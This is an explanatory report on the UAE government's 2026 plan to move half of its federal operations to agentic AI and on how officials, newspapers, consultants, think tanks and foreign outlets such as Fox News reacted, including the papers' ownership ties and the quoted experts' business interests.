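# How media and analysts reacted to the UAE's May 2026 government AI agents

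## What the UAE announced in April and launched in May 2026

On 23 April 2026 the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that it would move half of its federal sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a series of steps toward a goal with limited supervision. On 20 May the government launched its first four AI agents under the plan, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. UAE leaders presented the project as a world first. Journalists, industry analysts and former officials in several countries began to judge it within days of the April announcement. Some saw it as an example for other governments, and others saw it as a danger to people who depend on public services.

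### What an AI agent does

The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026), produced with the consultancy Capgemini, defines an AI agent as software that executes tasks autonomously in pursuit of a goal, within constraints set in advance. An agent chooses its next step based on what it finds and can act inside other computer systems, whereas older office automation follows a fixed script and a chatbot only responds to prompts.

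One example is trade licence renewal in Ajman, the smallest of the UAE's seven emirates, which the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad described in July 2026 in *Ajman becomes first government in UAE to launch headless government services*. The business owner receives an automatic notice before the licence expires and asks an assistant in the emirate's app to renew it. Some renewals require a valid commercial lease, which a different department handles, so the service connects to that department as well. If the lease also needs renewing, the assistant takes the owner through that first, and the licence renewal then continues automatically. Without the agent, the owner would have to deal with the two departments separately.

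At some point in this sequence the system requests approval, but Aletihad does not make clear whether the owner or an official gives it. Much of the argument about the UAE's plan concerns that step. In an AI-assisted service, AI prepares or speeds up the work and an official makes the decision. In an autonomous decision, an AI system decides and acts without an official approving that case. Human review, often called "human in the loop", requires that an official check the system's decisions or be able to overturn them. Agentic AI can be used under any of these arrangements, so a citizen cannot tell from the word "agentic" alone who will decide on an application.

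### The 23 April announcement

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's vice president and prime minister, announced the plan at a Cabinet meeting, on the directive of the president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan. His announcement was published as a short post on X and a longer official statement, and the differences between them have contributed to some of the later disagreement.

The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced Sheikh Mohammed's post in *From the UAE* (2026). He wrote that AI was "no longer a tool", that it "analyses, decides, executes, and improves in real time", and that it would become the government's "executive partner". The official statement, which the Dubai government's press office published as *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, also uses the phrase "executive partner", but there the partner's first task is to "support decisions",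 a more modest role than making them. The statement also gives the purpose of the whole transformation as "autonomous execution and decision-making", so a reader could expect either assistance or autonomy.

In the official statement, Sheikh Mohammed used the phrase "without human intervention" to describe AI models' existing ability to monitor changes, offer recommendations and run a series of actions on their own. He did not say that half of the government would operate without officials. Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former digital minister of Slovenia, conflated the two ideas in an essay that the Taipei Times (2026) carried on 7 May. In their account, the "executive partner" itself is supposed to decide and execute without human intervention.

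That goes further than the sentence they were drawing on, though they had some reason to read it that way. The press office's report on Sheikh Mohammed's 12 May review of the project, *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*, referred to models "capable of executing tasks and making decisions independently". By 2 September, the UAE Government (2026) was using more guarded language to explain the plan on its public web portal. It still said AI systems would "make decisions", but it described their tasks as "authorised" and said services would offer "human support when needed".

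The 50% target is also vague about what it measures. The April statement applies it to "sectors, services, and operations", which are three different kinds of thing, but gives no total and doesn't define when a service has moved to AI agents. It is unclear, for example, whether an income tax office that adds an agent to its help desk would count.

Sheikh Mohammed also set out how the government would judge its ministries. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI in two years* (2026) quotes the three measures from his post: speed of adoption, quality of implementation, and mastery of AI in redesigning government work. The official statement applies the assessment to ministers and directors general as well as the bodies they run. Neither version explains how "quality" will be scored or mentions wrong decisions or complaints. The statement promises a phased rollout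 across ministries, with continuous assessment of performance and impact.

Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president and deputy prime minister who also chairs the Presidential Court, oversees the project. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of Cabinet affairs, chairs the task force carrying it out. At the same meeting, the Cabinet also approved some less prominent measures. Under one of them, government bodies collect a person's data once and then share it, which is the kind of arrangement an agent needs to work across departments.

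### The Cabinet decisions of 18 May and the retreat of 20 May

The Cabinet met again on 18 May and turned the target into assignments. According to the official account, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, it approved a list of services for Phase One in four categories:

- citizens' services
- residents' services
- business sector services
- general public services

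The separate category for residents reflects the country's population, which is mostly foreign nationals. The account does not list the individual services in each category, so an outsider cannot tell whether, say, visa renewals or pension claims come first. Each ministry and federal body must form a team under its own minister or head to carry out the change, set the targets and choose the indicators for evaluating it. The Cabinet also launched a programme to train 80,000 federal employees.

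Two days later, more than 400 ministers and senior officials attended a retreat at Qasr Al Watan, the presidential palace in Abu Dhabi. Al Gergawi opened it with the most detailed account of the plan to that point, in a speech Aletihad published as *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI deployment* (2026). He compared agentic AI to "an additional team member who executes the tasks you assign". He then divided the project into five tracks, each under a minister or senior official: training, technology and data, internal operations, strategy and governance, and public services.

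Al Gergawi clarified the target in his speech by giving operations and services a 50% goal each. On that reading, the government could not reach its target by automating only its back offices. The goals for the strategy track are harder to interpret. It is meant to make complex decisions ten times faster and improve their accuracy and quality by 100%, but Aletihad's report includes no starting figure for either goal.

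The operations track was at an early stage. Zawya, a business news site, reported on a June workshop where more than 140 federal officials and specialists discussed ten areas of internal work, from human resources to facilities management. The minister responsible, Maryam Al Hammadi, said the track had begun by mapping what federal bodies do and choosing which operations to convert first.

### The first four agents

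The government launched its four agents during the retreat. The official report of the day, *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, describes each in about one sentence.

The procurement agent "supports procurement teams" and streamlines how the state finds suppliers, to make purchasing faster and more efficient. The tax auditing agent is meant to "enhance data verification and tax review processes", which the government expects to improve compliance, shorten audits and produce better results. The customer happiness agent, named after the UAE government's usual term for customer service, gives human "service agents" quick access to information so that they can answer the public sooner. The technical support agent "manages IT services and assists technical teams" in solving system problems, so that digital services stay available.

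In these descriptions, the agents mostly help officials. Only the technical support agent "manages" anything, and it manages computer systems. The official text does not describe the tax agent issuing assessments or the procurement agent awarding contracts. As described, the first four agents fit the definition of AI-assisted service much better than that of autonomous decision, and they do far less than the "executive partner" described in April. However, the descriptions are too brief to prove that the agents never act alone. The press office did not name the federal bodies that would use the agents or the companies that built them, or explain what an official must approve. In its news report of the launch, The National (2026) repeated the official descriptions almost unchanged and included a general definition of agents as AI that can make decisions with limited supervision.

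The four agents are different from the four Phase One categories. The categories sort public services by the people who use them, while the agents do particular jobs inside the government. On 21 May, a resident could not have used any of the four agents to renew a permit, although an employee answering the resident's questions might have been using one.

Federal bodies were already using similar software when officials called these agents the nation's first cohort. Al Gergawi said in his speech that his ministry was running around 140 agentic assistants. The World Economic Forum's report, published in April, describes a federal human resources agent that answers employees' questions about employment rules and supports more than 130 staff services. The agent resolves over 80% of questions about rules and policy by itself. The Forum notes that the agency behind it began with requests for information,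 which carried limited risk of a wrong ruling on someone's case.

### Federal government and emirates

The UAE is a federation, and the 50% target applies only to the national ministries and authorities run by its federal government. Each of the seven emirates (Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ajman, Umm Al Quwain, Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah) has its own ruler and government, with separate departments, apps and AI plans. The Ajman licence renewal is therefore a good example of agentic AI, but it is not evidence of progress toward the federal target.

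Reports often confuse the federal government with Dubai's, partly because the same people hold office in both. Sheikh Mohammed is ruler of Dubai as well as federal prime minister, which is why Dubai's press office publishes federal Cabinet decisions. His son Sheikh Hamdan is crown prince of Dubai and a federal deputy prime minister. On 4 May Sheikh Hamdan launched a plan, announced by the Dubai Media Office, to shift Dubai's private sector to agentic AI, also within two years. *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reports on his appearance in his federal role in November, when the partners joined the national project. The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026) describes a further Dubai programme, for the public sector, which will examine hundreds of possible uses in 33 government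 entities.

The Abu Dhabi Government (2025) has its own target of becoming the world's first fully "AI-native" government by 2027. Supporters of the federal plan often cite the emirate's public services app, TAMM, as The National did in its editorial *The UAE is on a journey to see what Agentic AI can do* (2026). In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the finance company Reem Finance, pointed to both TAMM and UAE Pass, the national digital identity system. UAE Pass is more relevant because federal services can build on it directly, while TAMM shows what one wealthy emirate has managed with its own departments.

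### The order of events and reactions

Much of the best-known commentary is about the April plan and came out before the government launched any of the four agents. The Indian magazine Business Today ran the headline *World's first AI-run government?* (2026) on the day of the announcement. An automated monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, filed the news under *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026) and classed it as a "hazard", its label for something that might cause harm but has not yet done so. A Fox News column followed around the first days of May. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that the announcement came "earlier this month", so they must have written their essay in April, though it appeared in Taipei in May. The National's editorial is time-stamped 3:14 a.m. on 20 May, hours before the launch.

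None of these writers could have assessed the procurement or tax agents. Their praise and warnings concern a target, a timetable and a few striking phrases. Two features were published after the launch, at the end of May. Aletihad (2026) asked technology experts whether the country's digital systems gave it a head start, and The National (2026) looked at what agents might mean for public services and work.

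| Date (2026) | What the government did | Reaction published |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Sheikh Mohammed announces the 50% target | Business Today asks whether this is the first "AI-run government"; the OECD monitor lists a hazard |
| After 23 April (undated) | | Computer Weekly interviews industry analysts about the April plan |
| About 3 May | | Fox News column on the April plan |
| 7 May | | Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan "reckless" in the Taipei Times |
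| 18 May | Cabinet approves the Phase One list | |
| 20 May, early morning | | Editorial in The National supports the plan |
| 20 May, later | Government launches the first four agents at the Abu Dhabi retreat | The National reports the launch |
| 24 May | | Aletihad publishes experts' views |
| 29 May | | The National publishes its feature on services and work |
| 10 June | Federal bodies hold a workshop on implementation | |
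| 27 November | 17 partners join the federal project | |

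## The case for moving first, and who makes it

Supporters of the 50% target argue that slow government costs residents and companies money, and that AI agents can remove much of the delay. They add that the UAE already has the digital identity system and connected services that agents need. They expect governments that adopt agents early to keep a lead over the rest, and think governments will quickly learn what works if the deadline is short. Ministers, two Abu Dhabi newspapers, and some consultants and technology executives have made this case, and several of them have a stake in the plan.

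### Delay as a cost

*UAE's agentic AI push could turn government into engine of economic speed* (Ibrahim, 2026) made the economic case in Aletihad four days after the launch. Delays in permits, licences, renewals and compliance checks are a hidden cost for companies. For example, a restaurant that is ready to open but lacks one permit still has to pay rent and wages. Jad Haddad, a partner at the consultancy Oliver Wyman, told Ibrahim that faster and more predictable services would help residents and investors as well as businesses. He expects the largest gains in services that handle many applications under fixed rules, require many documents and involve several government bodies. Immigration, licensing and procurement are among the likely early uses.

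Vasudha Khandeparkar, whom Ibrahim describes as an AI and data expert, said an agent could take over the routine steps of validating documents, checking applicants' eligibility, triggering approvals and passing applications between departments. Hetarth Patel of the software company WebEngage gave the example of starting a business. One request could set off the licence application, compliance checks, bank paperwork and visa steps, and later the renewal reminders, so the owner would no longer have to find out which office comes next.

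*From Digital Bureaucracy to Invisible Government* (2026), by the advisory firm APCO, argues that the online forms many governments already offer removed the queue but left applicants to coordinate between departments, which an agent could do for them. In an index APCO produced with Horizon Group, 69% of businesses and 47% of citizens had dealt with AI while using a public service, and about nine in ten of those users said it made the process faster and easier. The survey covers AI in general, and APCO doesn't present the figures as results for the UAE or for agents, but little other evidence in the supporters' case comes from people who use public services.

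The argument works best for delays caused by paperwork. An agent can't shorten a building inspection or a legally required notice period. None of the experts in Ibrahim's article estimated how much of the waiting comes from paperwork, or what it costs, so the saving is unknown.

### What the UAE already has

Khandeparkar told Ibrahim that an agent can act on its own only if it has structured workflows, trusted digital identity systems, connected platforms and reliable data. Supporters argue that the UAE has spent years building all of these. In the retreat speech that Aletihad published, Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of Cabinet affairs, traced the work to an e-government programme in 2001, a move to "smart government" in 2013 and a national AI strategy in 2017.

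The most impressive figures are for apps from individual emirates rather than federal systems. Bin Bishr's opinion article *Mira is a milestone* (2026) appeared with figures for the two best-known apps. Abu Dhabi's TAMM brings together more than 1,200 services and DubaiNow more than 380, so residents can pay bills and renew a vehicle registration in one place.

The UAE's head start is clearer in digital identity than in the links between federal bodies. Those bodies can build on UAE Pass, the national digital identity, but they are still connecting their own services. According to the official account in Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge Agent 'Mira'* (2026), the Cabinet met on 25 November, six months after the launch, and instructed all federal entities to connect their services to Mira, a planned assistant for people who use government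 services.

### Whether an early lead would last

Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister of state for artificial intelligence, argued for moving first in a speech at the 20 May retreat. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, he said that early adopters of agentic AI were poised to lead international rankings of governance and competitiveness, and that governments that fall behind risk "a widening capability gap".

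The official summary does not explain why the gap would widen when other governments can buy AI models too, often from the same companies. The best explanation is that a government also needs usable data, rewritten procedures and staff who can tell when an agent has made a mistake, all of which take years to develop. A government that has them can put each new model to work as it appears, while others are still preparing.

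Al Olama came closer to this version in November. Al Bayan's *حمدان بن محمد* (2026), an Arabic news report on the technology partners for FedAI, quotes him as saying that technologies change and that governments which invest in readiness and continuous learning keep their lead. FedAI is the shared system federal bodies are to use to build and run their agents, and the government wants it to accept new models over time.

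Late adopters, however, can copy procedures that worked elsewhere, avoid the ones that failed and buy products that other governments have already tested. Sheikh Mohammed has called the project "a model that will inspire the world". If other governments can easily follow that model, the UAE's lead will be shorter than Al Olama suggests.

Moving first could also matter for investment. Abhay Pandey, founder of the consultancy MAST Consulting Group, told Ibrahim that many countries are still debating policies and "risk boundaries" while the UAE has set targets and started work. He thinks this shows investors that political support will last and technology companies that they can deploy their products at scale.

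Another minister, Ohood Al Roumi, who now leads the project's training track, had described a slower route to the same goal in January, three months before the 50% target. *The UAE shows the difference between a government that uses AI* (Al Roumi, 2026) argues that the governments that succeed will be those that redesign themselves, not those that adopt tools fastest. Drawing on a regional study of public management, she wrote that the Arab governments that moved fastest had invested in data governance, cybersecurity and institutional readiness rather than launching the most pilots. She also wanted public algorithms to be explainable and citizens to know when and how government uses AI.

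Al Roumi's case is more persuasive than an argument for simply being first, but it sets a higher standard. Sheikh Mohammed's three measures for judging ministries include redesigning government work, as she would want. They also include speed of adoption, which a ministry could achieve by adding agents to unchanged procedures.

### The National's three articles

The National, an English-language daily in Abu Dhabi, published a news report, an editorial and a feature on the subject in the last two weeks of May.

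The National's news report of 20 May called the launch "a significant step forward" toward the 50% target. Otherwise it mostly passed on what officials had said, such as Sheikh Mansour's reference to a new "global model for the governments of the future". It included no comment from outside the government and did not say whether anyone had tested the agents before the launch. Such omissions are common in same-day reports of official events. The article is a reasonable record of the government's aims, but it gives little indication of whether the agents work.

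The editorial, time-stamped hours before the launch, made a fuller argument. The National praised the plan to train 80,000 employees as "another head start" and welcomed the decision to introduce agents throughout government, because that would turn AI from a tool for a few specialists into a "core capability". It said humans would "remain at the heart of public service". The paper called the two-year timetable "ambitious" but said it would provide "an opportunity to see what works and what doesn't".

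That last point is the best argument for a short deadline, even granting that some of the agents will fail. A ten-year programme can run for years before anyone has to judge it, and by then the officials who designed it may have moved on. A two-year deadline forces ministries to put agents into real use soon, so problems should appear while the people responsible are still in their posts.

But officials will learn from failures only if someone records them and can stop a bad agent, and the editorial doesn't name anyone who would do this. A minister judged partly on speed of adoption also has a reason to keep a weak agent running. The editorial's praise for a government-wide rollout fits poorly with its hope of learning from mistakes, because a trial in one or two departments could teach many of the same lessons while exposing fewer people to errors. The Cabinet's promised phased rollout could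 reduce this problem if ministries stop to examine the results of each phase.

The National's feature of 29 May has the widest range of voices and describes the agents in stronger terms than the government had used. The National wrote that officials had "unleashed" agents to "manage" tax auditing, technical support and procurement, though in the official descriptions only the technical support agent managed anything.

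Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, told the paper that governments should do more than replace staff with AI in their existing systems. He suggested giving each citizen a "personal AI concierge" with access to every government website, which could renew a driving licence and change a healthcare programme on request. The first four agents instead help officials inside existing departments.

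Daley thought his concierge could become reality within a decade or sooner. Mira may be an early test of that forecast. Sheikh Mohammed said in November that it would be available from March 2027 to everyone who uses federal services, and that they could ask for services in their own language and words. Daley was too cautious if Mira can complete transactions across departments by then, but his concierge will still be some way off if Mira mostly answers questions and directs people to the right form.

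Xavier Fresquet, who heads an AI centre at Sorbonne University Abu Dhabi, described the goal as "an invisible government that amplifies human autonomy". In his example, when someone's job or family situation changes, an agent coordinates the response across departments so that the person does not have to apply to each one. APCO also uses "invisible government" to describe the most ambitious of its three possible futures, in which people no longer notice the forms and clearances behind a service.

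This would be very convenient when the system handles a case correctly, but if it makes a mistake, the person may find it harder to tell which department was responsible. An agent that responds to family events also needs data about them, so departments would have to share more personal data with each other. Fresquet's quoted remarks address neither problem.

Amr Kamel, chief executive of Microsoft UAE, gave the more modest example of an application system that spots missing documents before the applicant submits the form. This is probably the easiest service in the feature to evaluate, because a ministry could compare how many applications it returned as incomplete before and after introducing the tool.

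Thomas Pramotedham, chief executive of the Abu Dhabi AI company Presight, said that UAE authorities already use the technology heavily. His company told the paper that it processes two million decisions a day within the UAE government, or about 23 a second. The feature does not define a "decision", and at that rate the count may well include small automatic steps, such as sorting a document, as well as rulings on people's applications. Presight gave no error rate and did not say how many of the decisions an official approves. Pramotedham's other examples, such as ambulance routing and the movement of patients through hospitals, come from systems he said were operating in Abu Dhabi. They show that public bodies there use Presight's software at scale, but not how many autonomous decisions the federal government makes.

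Raymond Khoury, who leads public sector work at the consultancy Arthur D Little in Dubai, was the most cautious of those who discussed services. He said the public would keep its confidence in agents only if governments gave them some tasks and left others mainly to people. He also called for legal guidelines and strong cybersecurity.

The government has acted on parts of this. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* reports that on 18 May the Cabinet approved the drafting of a federal law on AI in healthcare, which will cover legal liability and patients' rights. In November it approved a national security policy for computer systems and new rules on buying AI. But the health law would cover only one sector, and the Cabinet's published accounts do not list the tasks that must stay with people. The rest of the feature is mostly about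 jobs, including Daley's prediction that agents will soon be able to do any task a person does at a computer.

### Results so far and forecasts

At the retreat, Sultan Al Jaber, chief executive of the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC) and the UAE's industry minister, also presented figures from the company as lessons for the government. ADNOC uses more than 115 AI agents in functions such as human resources, finance, procurement and auditing. It has trained 20,000 employees to build agentic models for their own jobs, and 3,000 of those models are in active use. Use of agentic AI had reached 80% over the previous 90 days, though the Dubai Media Office did not explain in its account what the percentage refers to. The same day, Al Jaber told an Atlantic Council webcast that the UAE was using AI to run business operations and develop infrastructure. The Circuit's *UAE boosting use of AI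 in physical world* (2026) reported that ADNOC was deploying thousands of agentic and robotic applications.

These figures show that a large organisation in the UAE can get many of its employees to use agents. They are also relevant to the first four federal agents, because ADNOC's agents work in procurement and auditing too. But Al Jaber's figures all measure activity, and do not include the time ADNOC saved, the errors its agents made or how often employees had to correct them. An oil company's internal audit also differs from a government tax audit, where a mistake can leave a taxpayer with a wrong bill.

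The federal government's own figures have the same limitation. Al Gergawi did not say what his ministry's roughly 140 agentic assistants had achieved. The closest thing to a federal result is the World Economic Forum's figure that the human resources agent resolves over 80% of questions by itself. But that figure measures how often the agent finishes an exchange, and wrong answers might count as resolved.

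The forecasts are much bolder. Al Gergawi said the training track would give 80,000 federal employees the productive capacity of 800,000, a tenfold increase. In the same speech he cited global studies in which AI raised productivity by more than 40% in some sectors. A 40% increase would give those employees the capacity of 112,000, which is a useful gain but far below his target.

Later speed targets are less extreme, though they cover slightly different things. The May goal of making complex decisions ten times faster means cutting the time by 90%. The strategy the Cabinet approved in November aims to cut the time for carrying out operations and developing strategies by at least 50%. It also aims to improve the quality and accuracy of government work by 90%, but the published account gives no method for measuring this.

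Dubai's government has made a more specific forecast. Saseendran (2026), in *Dubai launches “City AI Agent” to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services*, reported that Sheikh Hamdan had approved 93 agents to free 812,000 working hours and save 151 million dirhams. That is about 8,700 hours per agent, or roughly a year's work for four or five full-time employees. Outsiders can check the forecast if Dubai later publishes the hours its departments saved.

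| Claim | Made by | Applies to | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 140 agentic assistants in use | Al Gergawi | One federal ministry | Count of tools |
| More than 115 agents and 3,000 active models | Al Jaber | ADNOC | Count of tools |
| Two million decisions a day | Presight | UAE authorities | Company's own count, with no definition |
| AI made services faster and easier for about nine in ten users | APCO | Users of AI in public services | Survey |
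| Capacity of 800,000 employees from 80,000 | Al Gergawi | Federal government | Target |
| Operations take at least 50% less time | UAE Cabinet | Federal government | Target |
| 812,000 working hours freed | Dubai government | Dubai | Forecast |
| A personal AI concierge within a decade or sooner | Daley | Governments in general | Forecast |

In November, Sheikh Hamdan said FedAI aimed to move from testing AI applications to using them in daily government work, according to Al Bayan. His wording suggests much of the federal project was still at the testing stage six months after launch. It would be unreasonable to expect firm results from every ministry by then, but the case for moving first still rests mainly on what supporters expect agents to do.

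### Who owns the newspapers

Sheikh Mansour, who oversees the agentic AI project, also controls The National. The Abu Dhabi government sold the paper in 2016 to International Media Investments (IMI), a subsidiary of a private company he owned, as Arab News' *Man City owner buys The National newspaper* (2016) reported. State Media Monitor, a database of state-linked media, lists the same chain of ownership in its June 2026 profile, *International Media Investments (IMI)*. The National's 20 May editorial supported the plan without mentioning the connection.

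Ownership alone does not show that Sheikh Mansour influenced the articles. Mina Al-Oraibi, editor of The National, rejected the idea that it is a government "mouthpiece" in an interview (Tobitt, 2024, *Editor of IMI-owned The National*). She said that four or five people decide the paper's editorials together and that there had been "no intervention whatsoever" since she became editor. She also said that, like every editor, she considers how the government, advertisers and people she needs access to will react. IMI gives the paper funding, so it does not have to make a profit.

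State Media Monitor takes a less favourable view. It found no public record of formal government directives to IMI's outlets, but also no published charter or outside body to protect their independence. It considers The National's reporting on business and international affairs professional, but says the paper avoids sensitive subjects, including domestic governance. A plan to change how half the federal government works falls under that heading. UAE law also restricts critical journalism, whoever owns the paper.

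Aletihad's publisher is Abu Dhabi Media Network. According to State Media Monitor's *Abu Dhabi Media Network (ADMN)*, the government of Abu Dhabi wholly owns the network and appoints its board and leadership. The emirate's government is separate from the federal one, but Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed leads both, and the federal plan began on his directive. On its website, the network describes Aletihad's coverage as objective and as news that "corresponds with the UAE national agenda".

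There are links to ADNOC as well. Sheikh Mansour sits on its board, according to the UAE Cabinet's *His Highness Sheikh Mansour Bin Zayed Al Nahyan*. Earlier official material named Al Jaber as chairman of Aletihad's publisher, but public sources disagree about who holds that post now.

Given these ties, the lack of criticism in the two papers is weak evidence that critics had little to say. The papers' articles are still useful for on-the-record statements from officials and executives, and The National let Khoury set out his conditions.

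### Who the quoted experts work for

Most of the experts in the two longer newspaper articles work for companies that sell AI, other software or advice. The table covers everyone quoted in Aletihad's article and those who discussed public services in The National's feature.

| Expert | Employer | Possible business interest |
|---|---|---|
| Amr Kamel | Microsoft UAE | Sells AI; Microsoft is a partner in the federal project |
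| Thomas Pramotedham | Presight | Sells AI to UAE authorities; Presight is a partner in the federal project |
| Raymond Khoury | Arthur D Little | Advises public sector clients |
| Jad Haddad | Oliver Wyman | Leads the consultancy's AI business |
| Lisa Lyons | Mercer | Advises employers on transformation |
| Abhay Pandey | MAST Consulting Group, MAS Tech Consulting | Sells consulting services |
| Hetarth Patel | WebEngage | Sells customer engagement software |
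| Vasudha Khandeparkar | Not given | Unknown |
| Mark Daley | Western University, Canada | None stated |
| Xavier Fresquet | Sorbonne University Abu Dhabi | None stated |

The interests of Microsoft and Presight became clearer in November, when both were among the 17 companies that joined FedAI, along with Google Cloud, IBM, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42. On the same day, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) listed both among the nine companies that will help train federal employees. Seven companies are in both groups. Neither announcement gave the value of any contract, so it is unclear how much each company stands to earn.

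The National (2025) reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and ADNOC would develop AI agents together and build them into ADNOC's operations. Kamel's optimism and ADNOC's adoption figures are therefore not fully independent evidence, because Microsoft has an interest in both.

Pandey told Ibrahim that the rollout would create demand for cybersecurity providers, governance specialists, cloud companies and the firms that connect computer systems. "Once government adoption grows, the surrounding needs grow with it," he said. He meant this as an argument for the plan, but it also explains why people in his line of work might welcome it whether or not public services improve.

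The experts may still be right. People who build government software often know more about it than anyone else, and companies usually have a reason to avoid promises that will embarrass them later. But the experts' business interests make them more likely to emphasise successes and leave out failures, so it is sensible to look for evidence that doesn't depend on their word.

A source's commercial interest matters more when a claim is hard to check. A ministry can test Kamel's claim about missing documents against its own records, so his employer matters little once the numbers are available. Presight's figure of two million decisions is harder to check because only the company and its government clients can count them. Some experts also gave advice that could work against their employers' interests. Khoury wanted governments to keep some tasks mainly with people. Lyons told Ibrahim that the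 public sector should build its own skills and avoid depending solely on outside technology providers, although a company that advises on workforce change could also benefit from that advice.

Khandeparkar told Aletihad that agents need guardrails and human oversight, but nobody in the article argued against the 50% target or its deadline. With this choice of experts, the article shows why supporters favour the plan but not how widely other experts share their view.

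### The Atlantic Council's study of the UAE

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published a more systematic assessment in May. *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026) scored the UAE on five areas, each worth up to five points, and gave it 17.3 out of 25, which places it in the "advanced" group, one level below the top. The scores combine international rankings with the authors' own reading of policies and institutions.

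| Area | Score out of 5 | Lowest score within the area |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic vision | 4.0 | Managing competition between the United States and China: 3 |
| Innovation | 3.8 | Research and development: 3 |
| Human capital | 3.3 | AI talent pool: 2 |
| Industrial capacity | 3.2 | Energy and water infrastructure: 2.5 |
| Governance capacity | 3.0 | Ethics guidelines and their implementation: 2.5 |

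The study supports much of the case for moving first. Ray and colleagues credit the UAE's long-term planning and flexible institutions with rapid progress in deploying AI, and they give its long-term vision a full five points. They also think other emerging economies can learn from its coordinating bodies and clear lines of authority.

The paper's lower scores concern parts of the argument that supporters tend to pass over quickly. The UAE's published principles for AI lack enforcement mechanisms, and the paper recommends enforceable standards for transparency and more independent oversight. It gives its lowest score to the talent pool, and cites a ranking that places the UAE 26th of 32 countries for the concentration of AI talent. Al Gergawi, citing a Microsoft report, told the retreat that the UAE leads the world in AI adoption, with a rate above 70%. Both can be true, because a population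 can use AI widely while the country has few people who can build or check it. A government needs such people to supervise its own agents.

The authors thank Google for its support of the report, so the company paid for part or all of the work. They also disclose that the UAE Embassy supports the wider work of the centre that published it, but say this support is independent of the report. The Atlantic Council requires donors to agree that the Council controls the content and conclusions. Google Cloud joined the federal project as a partner six months later.

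As with the newspaper experts' interests, the funding is a reason to look closely at the praise. Ray and colleagues make that fairly easy by publishing their individual scores and citing their sources. The funding is less likely to explain the criticism, since neither Google nor the embassy had an obvious reason to want a low score for ethics. The study's main limit here is that it assessed the UAE's general readiness for AI and did not test the four agents, so a score of 17.3 cannot show whether the tax agent checks returns accurately or the procurement agent saves money.

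## "AI-run government": how Fox News and other foreign outlets told the story

Foreign outlets often described the UAE's plan in starker terms than the Abu Dhabi newspapers did. Around 3 May the American broadcaster Fox News published an online column whose headline said that the UAE "plans AI-run government within two years". Other outlets used similar phrases before and after. "AI-run government" was an exaggeration, because the plan covers half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations, and the first four agents mostly help officials. However, UAE leaders had supplied much of the language behind the phrase.

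### The Fox News column

Kurt Knutsson, who wrote the column, writes about consumer technology under the name "CyberGuy". His column is for general readers and includes invitations to join his newsletter and take a quiz about online security. The column came out more than two weeks before the launch, so it covers the April plan and not the four agents.

Knutsson calls the plan "one of the most aggressive moves yet in the global AI race". He says agentic AI can make decisions and act "with minimal human input", and carry out "certain government tasks from start to finish". His examples are faster permit approvals, automated public services and systems that respond immediately to changes in demand. He thinks the plan will pressure other governments, including the United States, and suggests similar experiments there may start in states and cities. He also notes that every UAE federal employee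 will receive AI training, which he presents as the country's answer to fears about job losses.

He then turns to four worries:

- **Accountability:** When an AI system makes a government decision that turns out to be wrong, it may be unclear whether the system, its developer or the agency using it is responsible.
- **Privacy:** Governments already hold sensitive personal data, and wider use of AI could lead them to collect, analyse and store more of it.
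- **Bias:** Flawed data could affect who gets a service or an approval, or who faces enforcement, in ways that are hard to notice.
- **Trust:** People may not accept a machine's decision about their lives even if the system works as intended.

Knutsson attributes these worries to "critics" and "some experts", but he doesn't name any of them or quote anyone about the plan. He doesn't name supporters either, writing only that they think strong oversight and transparency can manage the risks. Readers can't tell who holds these views or whether they have studied the UAE. The worries are reasonable, but they would apply equally to an American state that used AI to issue permits.

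The objection most specific to the UAE is about speed. Knutsson writes that critics say the pace "leaves little room for error", but he doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that a ministry introducing an agent slowly can find a mistake while it affects only a few hundred people. If dozens of federal bodies introduce agents at once to meet a deadline, a similar mistake could affect many more people before anyone corrects it. The phased rollout promised in the official April statement is meant to reduce this risk, but Knutsson doesn't mention it.

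Knutsson writes that the UAE is "betting big", and that the plan could become a model for other governments or could expose problems with "transparency and control". He gives more space to the plan and its possible benefits than to its dangers. "Risky bet" would be a fair summary of part of the column's tone, but he doesn't use those words.

The phrase "AI-run" also appears only in the headline. In the column, Knutsson writes that the UAE will integrate agentic AI across "half of its government operations" and that AI will play "a central role". Only readers who went on to the column would get a fairly accurate idea of the April announcement.

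### Copies of the column

WFMD, a Maryland radio station, soon republished the column almost word for word on its website. It kept the CyberGuy copyright notice, the newsletter invitations and a line in capitals promoting another story, about jobs at risk from AI.

The Indian news outlet Punjab Kesari published a reworded version just after midnight on 4 May. *UAE Targets AI-Run Government in 2 Years* (2026) gives "News Desk" as its author and does not mention Fox News or Knutsson, but it makes the same points in nearly the same order, including all four worries. It also repeats the phrase "operational partner", which was Knutsson's rewording of Sheikh Mohammed's description of AI as an "executive partner". Like Knutsson's article, it singles out the United States as a country that might feel pressure to follow.

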